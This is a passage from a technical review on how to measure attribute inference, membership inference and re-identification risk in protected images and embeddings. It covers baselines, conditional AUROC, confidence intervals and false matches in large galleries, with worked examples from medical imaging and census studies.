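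The entropy also came from a single classifier. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers were overconfident, giving probabilities of almost 0% or 100%, which distorted the measurement. They retrained theirs on blended pairs of photographs with blended labels, a technique called mix-up, to make its probabilities less extreme. The change was reasonable, but it shows that entropy depends on the classifier's training as well as on what the image reveals. For example, an untrained classifier that gives 50% to everything has an entropy of 1 bit even on an unprotected photograph.

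High entropy for one classifier therefore cannot guarantee safety from another, though it could still be a good sign in practice. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides relevant evidence from a test of six defences that train a model to alter data while a built-in classifier tries to infer the private attribute. One, BDQ, trains the model to make that classifier uncertain, while most of the others train it to make the classifier wrong. The researchers then trained a new classifier on the altered data, as an informed attacker would. They scored both classifiers by rescaled accuracy, where lower values mean better protection.

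Against BDQ, the built-in classifier scored 18.2% for gender and 5.8% for identity, while the new one scored 56.0% and 30.8%. The other five defences did worse against the new classifier, which scored 62.9% to 65.7% for gender, so aiming for uncertainty may have helped a little, but it did not make the data safe. The data came from motion sensors, and the scores measure accuracy rather than entropy, so the experiment tests the assumption behind InfoScrub but not InfoScrub itself. Wang and colleagues' classifier was trained on unprotected photographs, so we don't know how well an informed attacker would have done.

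*Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection* (2020) explains that such failures happen in images because tiny changes designed to mislead one classifier often exploit weaknesses specific to it. Those changes don't affect a classifier with other weaknesses.

Mutual information avoids dependence on a particular classifier. It measures how much knowing e reduces uncertainty about s:

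I(s; e) = H(s) − H(s | e).

H(s) is the uncertainty before seeing the embedding, and H(s | e) is the average uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer. If half the people in a release are women, H(s) is 1 bit. If the ideal observer is left with 0.6 bits on average, the embeddings reveal 0.4 bits about sex.

In practice, nobody has the ideal observer. A real classifier's average loss on new cases, converted to bits, can't be lower than H(s | e), apart from chance variation. Subtracting this loss from H(s) therefore gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound is loose if the classifier is poor. To show that the leakage is small, a researcher would have to rule out every pattern in the embedding that a better classifier could use. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) notes that the number of samples needed for estimation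 typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and an image embedding can have 2,048.

McAllester (2018) proves in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the data, no reliable lower bound on mutual information calculated from N samples can grow faster than the logarithm of N. This limit matters most for attributes with many values, such as identity. For a yes-or-no attribute, mutual information is at most 1 bit, so the harder problem is showing that it is close to zero.

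Even an exact value of mutual information would not measure how difficult the attack is. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the secret it contains even though breaking the encryption might take an impossible amount of computing. Similarly, the original image always has at least as much mutual information with the sensitive attribute as any embedding computed from it, but an attacker with only a few hundred labelled examples may learn more from the embedding because the encoder has already organised the useful patterns.

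### Errors that distort the result

The lower-bound argument holds only if the test cases are new to the attack classifier. A common mistake is to divide a dataset by photograph instead of by person. If one photograph of a woman is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier can recognise her and repeat her label without learning what the attribute looks like in anyone else. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found evidence that diagnostic models sometimes rely on features of the patient rather than of the disease, including in records where the patient's health had changed. A person-disjoint split avoids this problem by putting all of a person's images on the same side, as Bajar and colleagues did with their brain scans. An overlap is legitimate only if the real attacker would already have labelled images of the same people, and researchers who assume this should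 say so.

Tuning the attack on the test data also inflates the result. Suppose a researcher tries 20 attack classifiers that have learned nothing and tests each on 200 cases, half of them positive. Each should score about 50%, but chance moves the scores by a few points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 57% on average. Reporting only that score would wrongly suggest a leak. To prevent this, researchers choose the classifier, its settings and its threshold on a separate validation set, and use the test set once.

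The validation data must also go through the same processing as the test data. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined thirteen methods for protecting faces and found that ten used the same four thresholds, which researchers had copied from paper to paper since 2021. With these thresholds, the software was supposed to wrongly match different people about 1% of the time. On whole photographs, which several of the methods used, the actual rate was 2.3% to 5.4%.

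Without a confidence interval, a success rate that arose by chance can be mistaken for a real effect. For a rate p measured on n independent cases, the standard error is approximately √(p(1 − p)/n). An attack that is right in 60% of 200 cases has a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%, which narrows to about 58% to 62% with 2,000 cases. If each person contributes several photographs, the cases are not independent, and the calculation should treat people as the units.

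Parlayıcı and colleagues compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping: they draw many new samples from the test images and recalculate the result for each sample. When they compare two conditions on the same images, they resample the per-image differences, because an image that is difficult in one condition is often difficult in the other. They also test significance separately for each of the four face recognition models, since an average can hide a model that showed no effect.

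An interval based only on the test cases doesn't account for randomness in training. Wasif and colleagues repeated their experiment 30 times with different random starting points, and success rates after 80 passes typically varied by four to six points between runs. Their method's lead over the next best was 4.2 points. If the runs were independent and followed a bell curve, about 30% of comparisons between single runs would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order. Averaging over 30 runs makes the lead much more credible, with a 95% interval of roughly one to seven points.

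### People whom the average hides

An attack with a 60% success rate on a balanced test could be right 60% of the time for everyone, or it could be right every time for a fifth of the people and no better than chance for the rest. In the second case, that fifth has no protection, even though the average is the same.

The best evidence that this can happen comes from membership inference, which targets people in a model's training data. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, used seven medical datasets and trained 200 models on each, every one on a random half of the patients. Each record was thus in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 100. The researchers compared the two groups' confidence in their predictions for that record. If the averages are μ₁ and μ₀ and the variances σ₁² and σ₀², the AUROC for the record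 is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. This is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. A patient's score is the highest score among that patient's records, because exposing one record is enough to expose the patient.

The attack did little better than guessing over whole datasets, but it succeeded almost every time for a small group of patients. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle told Physics World in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. In a collection of skin images, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.95 or more for about one in ten patients with the largest model and for none with the smallest. This collection had no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each image as a separate patient.

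The people at greatest risk often belonged to small groups. Patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, appeared 126% more often in the most exposed 1% of emergency department records than their share of the dataset would predict.

In early experiments, Knolle and colleagues underestimated the risk because they split the data by record instead of by patient. A model that had not trained on one of a patient's X-rays might still have trained on a very similar one, which made it harder to distinguish from a model that had trained on that X-ray. In attribute inference, the same mistake usually makes the attack look stronger.

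Knolle and colleagues leave open whether other attacks affect people as unequally. Attribute inference doesn't depend on what a model has memorized from its training data, so unusual patients aren't necessarily the most exposed. A researcher could test this by training many attack classifiers on different auxiliary data and counting how often they infer each person's attribute correctly.

That count can include people who aren't exposed. The program that always answers "no tube" is right every time about 900 patients, but it reveals nothing about them. A person is exposed only if the attacker can tell that the answer about them is more reliable than a guess. Researchers can check this by measuring the classifier's precision on the cases where it is most confident, separately for each value of s and each group of people.

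## What the success rate must be compared with

Suppose the hair-colour company infers race correctly for 60% of the customers who cover their faces. If 60% of all its customers belong to one racial group, the company could have done as well by guessing that group every time. If it could have been right for only 40% without the photographs, the covered photographs revealed some information about race. Researchers use four reference points to distinguish these cases.

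| Reference point | What the attacker uses | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | Only how common each value of s is | Anything the attack learned about individual people |
| Imputation | Facts already known about the person, such as age or postcode | What the protected data add to those facts |
| Task label alone | Only y | What the protected data reveal beyond the permitted prediction |
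| Raw-data baseline | The unprotected image or representation | How much the protection removed |

The first three are lower reference points, because they measure what an attacker could achieve without the protected data. The fourth measures what the attacker could achieve if the data were unprotected.

Let k stand for the facts that the attacker already knows about a person. An ideal guesser who has only k is right with probability

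E[maxₛ P(s | k)].

If k is empty, this is the majority baseline, and if k contains only y, it is the rate for the task label alone. More facts can't make an ideal guesser less accurate. A floor that leaves out something the attacker knows is therefore too low and makes the attack look better than it is.

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attack on an anonymised table of professions that infers the sex of construction workers and is right 98% of the time. If 98% of construction workers are men and the attack answers "male" for all of them, it has learned nothing about any individual, even though its success rate looks like a serious leak when compared with a 50% baseline for the whole table.

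A fair comparison changes only one thing. If A(k) is the success rate without the protected data and A(e, k) the rate with them, the data contribute

Δ = A(e, k) − A(k),

provided that everything else about the attacker stays the same. Oksuz and colleagues define a difference of this kind for attacks that exploit a model's explanations, and note that many studies also changed the optimiser, the query strategy or the architecture. In those studies, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the explanations. For an attack on images, the guesser without the image should have the same labelled people to learn from, and the researcher should tune it with the same care.

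### How much of the signal survives protection

A data holder who masks photographs wants to know how much of the attack's success the mask has removed. If A_raw is the success rate on unprotected data, A_protected the rate on protected data and A_floor one of the three floors, the share of the signal that remains is

R = (A_protected − A_floor) / (A_raw − A_floor).

R is 0 if the attack does no better than the floor on protected data, and 1 if it works as well as it did without protection. Suppose always guessing the most common race is right for 40% of customers, and the attack is right for 80% of uncovered faces and 60% of covered ones. Then R = (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, so the mask has removed half of the attack's advantage over the floor.

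R depends on the floor, which is the success rate without photographs. Suppose the company also knows every customer's postcode and uses it in all three cases, and its success rates are then 52% without photographs, 82% with uncovered faces and 62% with covered ones. R falls to (62 − 52) / (82 − 52) = 0.33, although the photographs are the same.

R describes the protection and not the danger. It is 0.5 when a mask lowers the success rate from 80% to 60% over a floor of 40%, and also when it lowers the rate from 44% to 42%. To describe the danger, Francis and Wagner divide the attack's gain by the room left above the baseline:

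(A_attack − A_floor) / (1 − A_floor).

An attack that raises the success rate from 10% to 30% scores 0.22 on this measure, while one that raises it from 75% to 95% scores 0.8. Both gain 20 points, but victims of the second attack can much less plausibly deny what it infers. The measure is less reliable near certainty, where a rise from 99% to 99.9% scores 0.9 but could easily be measurement error. Francis and Wagner apply it to a score that combines precision with the share of people for whom the attack makes a prediction, so that an attack on a few exposed people still counts.

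R means very little if the attack barely beats the baseline on raw data. He and Zhang's attack on an encoder trained with gender labels inferred race correctly in 42.2% of cases, compared with a majority baseline of 42.1%. If the rate on masked data happened to be 42.3%, R would be 2.

R also misleads when the researcher's attack on raw data is weak. Suppose the company has only 300 labelled photographs, and half of its customers belong to the most common group. A classifier trained directly on the pixels is right for 58% of new customers, and one trained on the encoder's representations is right for 70%. If the researcher treats the representation as the protected version, R = (70 − 50) / (58 − 50) = 2.5. Encoding only makes existing information easier to use, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes, so this result does not mean that the representation contains more information about race than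 the photographs do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a measure that includes only the information a chosen family of predictors can use, and an encoder can increase that amount.

A value of 2.5 is clearly wrong, but the same mistake is harder to notice when R stays below 1. If the floor is 50%, the protected attack reaches 65% and the researcher's raw-data attack reaches 70%, R is 0.75. If a better raw-data attack would have reached 90%, the correct value is 0.38, and the protection is more effective than it appears. A weak attack on the protected data has the opposite effect, making the protection look better than it is. Each attack's measured rate is a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve, but R isn't a bound in either direction, so studies should report the floor and both attack rates alongside it.

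Anyone who has the raw photograph can usually mask it and then run the attack for masked photographs, so the best raw-data attack can't be worse than the best attack on protected data. Researchers can partly remedy the problem by including this option among the raw-data attacks, which keeps R from exceeding 1 except by chance.

The remedy fails if the protection uses s. He and colleagues tested a method that subtracts from each embedding a component calculated from that patient's value of s. The method was meant to hide s, but among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised one attack's AUROC from 0.803 to 0.946. With a floor of 0.5, R is 1.47. An attacker who doesn't know s can't apply this method to the original embeddings, so the increase may come from information about s that the method added to the release.

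### When the attack is only imputation

Several well-known attacks looked much weaker once other researchers compared them with a better baseline. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues inferred a patient's genetic marker from a model that predicts the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin. *DeSIA* (2025) notes that the marker's correlation with the dose raised doubts about how much the model had leaked. According to Francis and Wagner, the attack's precision was 22% better than guessing from how common each marker is, but only 3% better than that of the same attack on patients whose records were not in the model's training data.

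A similar dispute concerned the 2010 US census. In 2019 John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported an attack that correctly rebuilt individual records for 46% of the population from published tables. Ruggles and Van Riper showed in 2021 that random assignment from national statistics gave records of similar quality. Abowd also argued that the attack could infer people's race and ethnicity from their age, sex and census block. Francis replied in 2022 that guessing each block's most common race and ethnicity worked even better. In 2023 the bureau revised its analysis to exclude everyone whom that guess would get right. Among the rest, it found an attack with 95% precision, but only for 0.3% of the population. Comparison with the stronger baseline therefore removed most of the apparent leak.

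Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested the problem systematically. They studied attacks that use a model to fill a gap in one of its training records, such as a patient's ethnicity. Their argument has four steps:

1. To fill the gap, the attacker uses the rest of the record and some knowledge of how the attributes go together in the population.
2. Someone with the same knowledge can estimate P(s | k) and choose the most probable value, without any access to the model.
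3. The model is therefore responsible only for the accuracy beyond what this guesser achieves.
4. If the attack works equally well on people outside the training data, even that extra accuracy comes from general patterns that the model learned, and not from the individual's record.

They used two datasets, one with 925,128 records from Texas hospitals and one with 1,676,013 records from the US census. For each experiment, they trained a small neural network on 50,000 records to predict a patient's surgical procedure from the hospital data, or whether a person earned more than $90,000 from the census data. To impute s, they trained a separate network on other records from the same source. The table shows how often each method was right.

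| Method | Census: gender | Census: race | Hospitals: gender | Hospitals: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Attack that checks which completed record looks like training data | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Attack that picks the value giving the most confident correct prediction | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
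| The same confidence, multiplied by the imputed probability | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

On three of the four attributes, neither of the first two attacks beat the majority baseline. The combined attack did best, but most of its success came from imputation, since imputation alone scored only one to five points lower. Jayaraman and Evans describe the combined attack and imputation as similar. That seems right for three of the attributes, where the gap is one or two points. The five-point gap for gender in the census data is too large to be explained by variation between runs, which had a standard deviation below one point.

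All these attacks need only black-box access. Jayaraman and Evans also designed a white-box attack. The attacker uses records with known s to find the ten neurons in the model whose activity is most strongly correlated with the sensitive value, and then averages their activity for each new record. This is similar to an attack on a representation, because e is also a list of numbers from inside a network.

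The attacks were compared by ranking 10,000 people by how likely each was to have a particular sensitive value, then checking how many of the top 100 had it. The value was Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital data (28% of patients) and Asian race in the census data (about 6% of people). The table shows precision for attackers with 5,000, 500 or 50 labelled records. Both attacks use a decision tree to combine the imputed probability with the information from the model.

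| Method | Hospitals: 5,000 | Hospitals: 500 | Hospitals: 50 | Census: 5,000 | Census: 500 | Census: 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| With black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% | 89% | 27% | 60% |
| With white-box access | 64% | 51% | 50% | 87% | 85% | 73% |

Access to the model hardly helped an attacker who had 5,000 labelled records, but white-box access helped a great deal when the attacker had only 50 or 500, because the model had learned patterns from 50,000 records that the attacker could not learn from so few. White-box access also helped when the attacker's records came from a different population. When the attacker's 5,000 records all came from small hospitals, the precision of imputation fell to 44%, while the ten neurons alone gave 49%.

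Judging by the census figures, part of this advantage seems to come from a weak baseline. Imputation was right for 55% of its top 100 with 50 records but only 25% with 500. More data should not make a good method less accurate, so the imputation network probably made poor use of the 500 records. A simpler method might have narrowed the 60-point gap.

The extra information came from general patterns, not individual records. In the hospital data, an average of 39 Hispanic patients per run had a low imputed probability but a high white-box score. When Jayaraman and Evans removed these patients from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 were still exposed. Training with differential privacy didn't reduce the attack's precision. Jayaraman and Evans still count this as a privacy risk if the patterns were not public. A correct inference can do a person the same harm whether the model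 learned from that person's record or from other people's.

In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) object that the comparison favours imputation, because an ideal imputer learns from data with the same distribution as the target's, which an outsider seldom has. They compared two black-box attacks with ideal imputation and with "practical" imputation, which uses data with a different distribution. On a well-known set of income records, the attacks were right in 70.0% and 70.6% of cases, ideal imputation in 74.5% and practical imputation in 65.1%. Practical imputation was also less accurate than the attacks on hospital data, but on a third dataset it was right in 63.0% of cases and the attacks in 62.6% and 61.2%. The objection is sound, though how much it matters depends on how different the attacker's data are from the target's.

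Kabir and colleagues conclude that practical imputation is the right baseline. Francis and Wagner prefer the strongest predictor available, trained on all the original data except the target's, even though no real attacker would have those data. Comparison with practical imputation shows how much a particular attacker gains from the release, while comparison with the strongest predictor shows whether the release discloses something about a person that could not be inferred from general patterns.

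For masked images and representations, the attacker has data computed from the target's own picture, which the attackers in these experiments did not. An imputer that uses only age and hospital makes the same prediction for two patients who share both, even if a chest tube is visible in only one of their X-rays. Imputation should therefore explain less of the success, but it can still contribute. For example, a covered photograph may show grey hair, from which the attacker can infer a customer's age and then a likely illness. If the attacker already knew the customer's age, the photograph added nothing to that inference. Giving the imputer the same facts and the same labelled people as the attack classifier would show how much the image or representation adds. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* similarly compares its attack with a baseline that doesn't use the protected representation.

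### What the permitted label gives away

The recipient is entitled to y, so whatever y implies about s is not a failure of the protection. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) measured how much labels reveal about gender in two collections of labelled photographs, COCO and imSitu. A classifier given only the correct labels inferred the main person's gender in 67.72% of cases in COCO and 68.26% in imSitu. When comparing these rates with what a model's predictions reveal, the study added errors to the labels until they were only as accurate as the predictions. Without this step, the label-only floor would be too high for a recipient who gets imperfect predictions of y.

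He and colleagues separate the two sources of an attack's success. Imputation through the label is possible whenever y and s are associated. Conditional leakage is what e reveals about s among people with the same y. They studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, in which y is pneumothorax and s is a chest tube. Their totals give the following counts:

| | Chest tube | No chest tube | Total |
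|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

He and colleagues measure the association between the label and the attribute by

β = P(y = 1 | s = 1) − P(y = 1 | s = 0).

Pneumothorax appears in 88.1% of the images with a tube (1,253 of 1,423) and 10.9% of those without one (1,943 of 17,814), so β is about 0.77.

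Now suppose an attacker has no images and ranks the cases by diagnosis alone, with pneumothorax first. To find the AUROC, draw one image with a tube and one without. In 78.45% of such pairs, only the image with the tube shows pneumothorax, and the attacker ranks the pair correctly. In 20.25%, the diagnoses are the same, which is a tie and counts as half. In the remaining 1.3%, the ranking is wrong. The AUROC is 0.7845 + ½ × 0.2025, or about 0.886. In general, the task label alone gives

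AUROC = ½ + |β| / 2.

He and colleagues call this value the imputation ceiling, because no attacker who has only y can exceed it.

Accuracy would not reveal this inference at all. Only 39% of the images with pneumothorax show a tube, so the best guess for every image is still "no tube", whatever the diagnosis. Guessing from the task label therefore gives the same accuracy as the majority baseline, 92.6%, even though the diagnosis greatly changes the probability of a tube.

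### Why an attack above the ceiling proves a leak

Suppose that e reveals nothing about s beyond what y reveals. Among images with the same diagnosis, those with and without a tube then get scores from the same distribution, and the attack ranks half of these pairs correctly. When the diagnoses differ, the attack can benefit only from recognising the diagnosis. Let a be the probability that it gives a random image with pneumothorax a higher score than a random image without. Adding up the three kinds of pairs gives

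AUROC = ½ + β(a − ½).

Since a lies between 0 and 1, the AUROC can't exceed ½ + |β| / 2. This ceiling applies to any attack, including one that receives y as well as e. An AUROC above it therefore proves conditional leakage, provided the difference is too large to be chance. He and colleagues found such a difference in the original embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. An attack on these embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.934 (95% interval 0.922 to 0.944), compared with an interval of 0.875 to 0.896 for the ceiling.

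An AUROC below the ceiling does not prove that the sensitive attribute is hidden. If the hospital released only e = s − y for each X-ray, the attacker would see 0 both for patients with pneumothorax and a tube and for patients with neither. With the counts above, the best attack on e alone would have an AUROC of 0.61, far below the ceiling of 0.886. But anyone who also knew the diagnosis could calculate s = e + y and be right about every patient.

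The comparison fails because one attacker has only e and the other has only y. About 80% of the pairs in this example have different diagnoses, so the overall AUROC depends mostly on how well the attack ranks those pairs. An attack can rank them badly and still separate patients who have the same diagnosis. He and colleagues saw this with real embeddings. After an attempt to erase the tube information, the attack's overall AUROC was 0.804, but it could still separate patients with the same diagnosis.

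Researchers use this comparison as evidence of protection. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) reports an attacker accuracy of 0.548 on CelebA photographs, at or below the rate achievable from the task label alone. Its method aims to remove differences among people with the same label, so it may leak little, but showing this would require measuring the attack's accuracy separately for each label.

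### Conditional AUROC

To measure what remains within each diagnosis, He and colleagues give the attacker both e and the true y. They calculate one AUROC for the images with pneumothorax and another for those without, and then take a weighted average:

AUROC_cond = v₁ × AUROC(s | y = 1) + v₀ × AUROC(s | y = 0).

Each weight is its group's share of the pairs in which both images have the same diagnosis but only one has a tube. There are 1,253 × 1,943 such pairs with pneumothorax and 170 × 15,871 without, so v₁ is about 0.47 and v₀ about 0.53. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis scores 0.5, because everyone within a group has the same diagnosis. On the original RAD-DINO embeddings, the conditional AUROC was 0.870, so the embeddings revealed much more about chest tubes than the diagnosis did.

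The 170 images that show a tube but no pneumothorax determine more than half of the result. Because there are so few of these cases, chance has a large effect on that part of the average, which is one reason to report each group's AUROC separately. Another reason is that an attack may rank one group well and the other backwards, and the two results can cancel out in the average.

An extreme case tests these definitions. Let y and s be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let e be their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The four possible cases are equally likely:

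| y | s | e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The majority baseline is 50%. The label alone doesn't help, because β is 0 and the imputation ceiling is 0.5. An attacker who sees only e = 1 learns that y and s differ, but s is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. An attack on e alone therefore has a success rate of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5, which match every floor. But an attacker who also knows y can determine s with certainty. The mutual information I(s; e) is 0 bits, while I(s; e | y) is 1 bit, the full entropy of s.

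Conditional AUROC detects this leak only if the attack can use e differently for each value of y. Suppose the attacker ranks everyone by e. The AUROC is 1 among people with y = 0, where e equals s, and 0 among people with y = 1, where e is the opposite of s. The groups have equal weight, so the average is 0.5, as if there were no leak. Adding y as an input to a linear classifier doesn't help, because the classifier still ranks both groups by e in the same direction. A separate classifier for each group, or a neural network that can learn the interaction between y and e, gets a conditional AUROC of 1.

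In this example e contains no information about y either, so nobody would release it for predicting y. The attacker would have to learn y from another source. A hospital that shares embeddings so that other centres can train a diagnostic classifier usually supplies the diagnoses too.

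## When the attribute is a person's identity

A classifier suits an attribute with few possible values, such as whether a patient has a chest tube. To identify someone, however, attackers usually compare the protected image or embedding with other records and pick out those that seem to show the same person. The difficulty depends on how many people the attacker has to tell apart and on whether the right person is among them.

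### Four tasks called identification

Researchers use the word "identification" for at least four tasks, and a success rate for one can't stand in for another.

Classification among known people uses a model with one output per person. Song and Shmatikov's attack on 500 people worked this way. The attacker needs labelled photographs of all the known people, and the model can only assign a photograph to one of them.

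Verification compares two records to decide whether they show the same person. A phone does this when it checks its owner's face. George and colleagues tested verification on pairs of face photographs. The model doesn't need to have seen either person before.

Ranked search compares one record, called the query, with a collection of reference records, called the gallery, and sorts the gallery by similarity. Tests usually guarantee that the gallery contains the person in the query, so the attacker can take the top result.

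In an open search, the person may not be in the collection at all. The hair-colour company might look for a customer among photographs from a social network that she never joined. Some photograph will still rank first, so the company must also decide whether the best match is good enough to believe. Most real attackers would face an open search, but researchers often test something easier. *Optic Disc Fundus Images Retain Biometric Identity Signals Under Deep Learning*, for example, covers only verification and lists this as a limitation.

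### Scores for pairs and for searches

Matching starts with a similarity score. Let S(e, e′) be the score for two embeddings, and suppose that the attacker declares a match when S is at least some threshold t. Two rates describe the result:

- false accept rate: FAR(t) = Pr[S ≥ t | different people]
- true accept rate: TAR(t) = Pr[S ≥ t | same person]

A lower threshold accepts more same-person pairs and more different-person pairs. To compare two encoders fairly, a researcher sets each one's threshold to give the same false accept rate, such as one in 10,000, and reports their true accept rates. George and colleagues compared CLIP with ArcFace this way.

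In ranked search, rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the most similar record in the gallery shows the same person. It needs no threshold, but it depends on how many people are in the gallery and how many references each person has.

The linkability score, which Bajar and colleagues take from earlier research on biometrics, measures how well S separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Let H mean that two records come from the same person. Bayes' rule turns a score t into the probability P(H | t). It needs to know how often each kind of pair gets that score, and it needs a prior, P(H), which is the probability of a match before anyone looks at the score. The linkability score is

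D = ∫ p(t | H) × max(0, P(H | t) − P(not H | t)) dt.

Only scores that make "same person" the more likely explanation count towards D. D is 0 if there are no such scores, and 1 if same-person pairs and different-person pairs never get the same score.

Suppose that 70% of same-person pairs score high, 20% medium and 10% low, and that 10% of different-person pairs score high, 20% medium and 70% low. With a prior of one half, the probability that a high-scoring pair comes from the same person is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. Medium scores are uninformative and low scores suggest different people, so only high scores contribute to D, which is 0.7 × (0.875 − 0.125) = 0.525. If only one pair in 100 comes from the same person, the probability for a high-scoring pair falls to 0.07, and D is 0. The encoder is the same in both cases, so linkability scores are comparable only if they use the same prior.

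### False matches in a large gallery

In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues used deep learning to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient, and believed they were the first to do so. They used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Their network passes two X-rays through identical branches, merges the results and outputs one similarity score. They trained it on 800,000 pairs, half of which were two X-rays of the same patient, and tested it on 100,000 pairs from patients who were not in the training data.

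The network accepted 92.87% of same-patient pairs and 1.78% of different-patient pairs, with an AUROC of 0.994. A version with a higher true accept rate still recognised 86% of same-patient pairs taken twelve years apart. Maps of the regions that influenced the network highlighted the ribs and the outline of the chest, which change little over time. However, the attack needed a lot of training data. With 100,000 training pairs instead of 800,000, the AUROC was only 0.861.

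Half of the test pairs came from the same patient, whereas a search compares one right person with many wrong ones. If the gallery contains N other people and each comparison has a false accept rate f, the attacker should expect N × f false matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

With f = 1.78% and 100 other people, that chance is already 83%. The table applies the rates from the chest X-ray test to larger galleries, assuming each gallery includes one X-ray of the right patient. The last column shows false matches at a much stricter false accept rate.

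| Other people in the gallery | False matches at 1.78% | Share of matches that are correct | False matches at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 84% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 34% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 178 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 17,800 | 0.005% | 100 |

In a test of ranked search, however, Packhäuser and colleagues found that the most similar X-ray came from the same patient for 99.63% of queries. This is compatible with the table because ranked search doesn't use the threshold. The right patient only has to score higher than everyone else, even if many others also exceed the threshold. But if the patient isn't in the gallery, the top result is always wrong, and the attacker needs a threshold to detect the error.

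The same arithmetic applies to human memory. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, 33 radiologists each read ten chest X-rays. At least a day later, they saw six X-rays of patients from the first round and six of new patients. They said they remembered 50.0% of the returning patients and 20.2% of the new ones. In a dataset of 100 X-rays that includes one patient the radiologist has seen before, a claimed memory would therefore be right only 2.44% of the time. The study gives 0.25% for larger datasets, which matches the formula's result for about 1,000 X-rays.

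Rank-1 accuracy also falls as the gallery grows. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, simulated this effect. They gave each imaginary person 1,000 random features and searched for that person with a noisy copy. They set the noise so that the right person came first about 38% of the time among 157 people, as in an earlier experiment that matched photographs to faces reconstructed from brain scans. They then enlarged the gallery to match groups of people in the Pittsburgh area:

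| Possible matches | Number of people | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the earlier experiment | 157 | 37.6% |
| Black women aged 25 to 29 | 6,500 | 8.6% |
| Women aged 25 to 29 | 70,000 | 2.4% |
| Women aged 20 to 49 | 423,000 | 0.9% |
| Adults aged 20 to 49 | 865,000 | 0.6% |

An accuracy of 0.6% among 865,000 people is about 5,000 times better than chance, compared with 59 times for the smallest group. An attack can be thousands of times better than chance and still be wrong more than 99% of the time. Everyone in the simulation is equally hard to recognise, but real people vary, so a few could be much more exposed than these averages suggest.

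The table also shows that an attacker who knows a person's sex, age and race can search for their identity among 6,500 people instead of 865,000. The gain is smaller if the attacker infers these attributes from the embedding used for matching, since a good matching method already uses that information.

### The dispute over near-identical images

Packhäuser and colleagues trained their network to recognise patients. In *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings from foundation models, large encoders pretrained for general use, also reveal identity. They reported re-identification rates of 40.3% for colour photographs of the retina, 46.3% for optical coherence tomography (cross-sections of the retina made with light) and 25.9% for chest X-rays. When they trained a network to re-identify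 patients, the rates on their own data rose to 82.3%, 93.9% and 63.7%.

Engelmann, Wagner, Keane and colleagues disagreed in the same journal in 2026. They attribute the matches to nearly identical pictures, not to anything special about foundation models. A clinic may photograph the same eye twice within a minute, with the same camera, lighting and framing. If one picture is the query and the other is in the gallery, almost any method of comparing images will match them, even if it would fail on a picture taken the following year. Nebbia and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

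The dispute is about whether the encoder makes patients easier to match and how much danger this poses to them. To answer the first question, a researcher can use an image-similarity baseline, which runs the same queries through a simple comparison of pixels. If pixels match patients about as often as embeddings do, the encoder has added little. To answer the second, the researcher should remove near-duplicates and measure again, because a match between two pictures from one visit helps only an attacker who already has another picture from that visit. An attacker could have one if a clinic contributed the two pictures to different public datasets, but an attacker with a scan from another hospital needs features that persist between visits.

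Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, measured how much near-duplicates matter for retinal photographs. They wanted to find images filed under the wrong patient, but an attacker could use the same method. They trained an encoder to recognise individual eyes from 227,004 photographs of 21,851 eyes in the Rotterdam Study, a long-running health study. For each query, the gallery contained only earlier photographs. When a visit produced several photographs of the same part of the retina with the same camera, they kept only the last.

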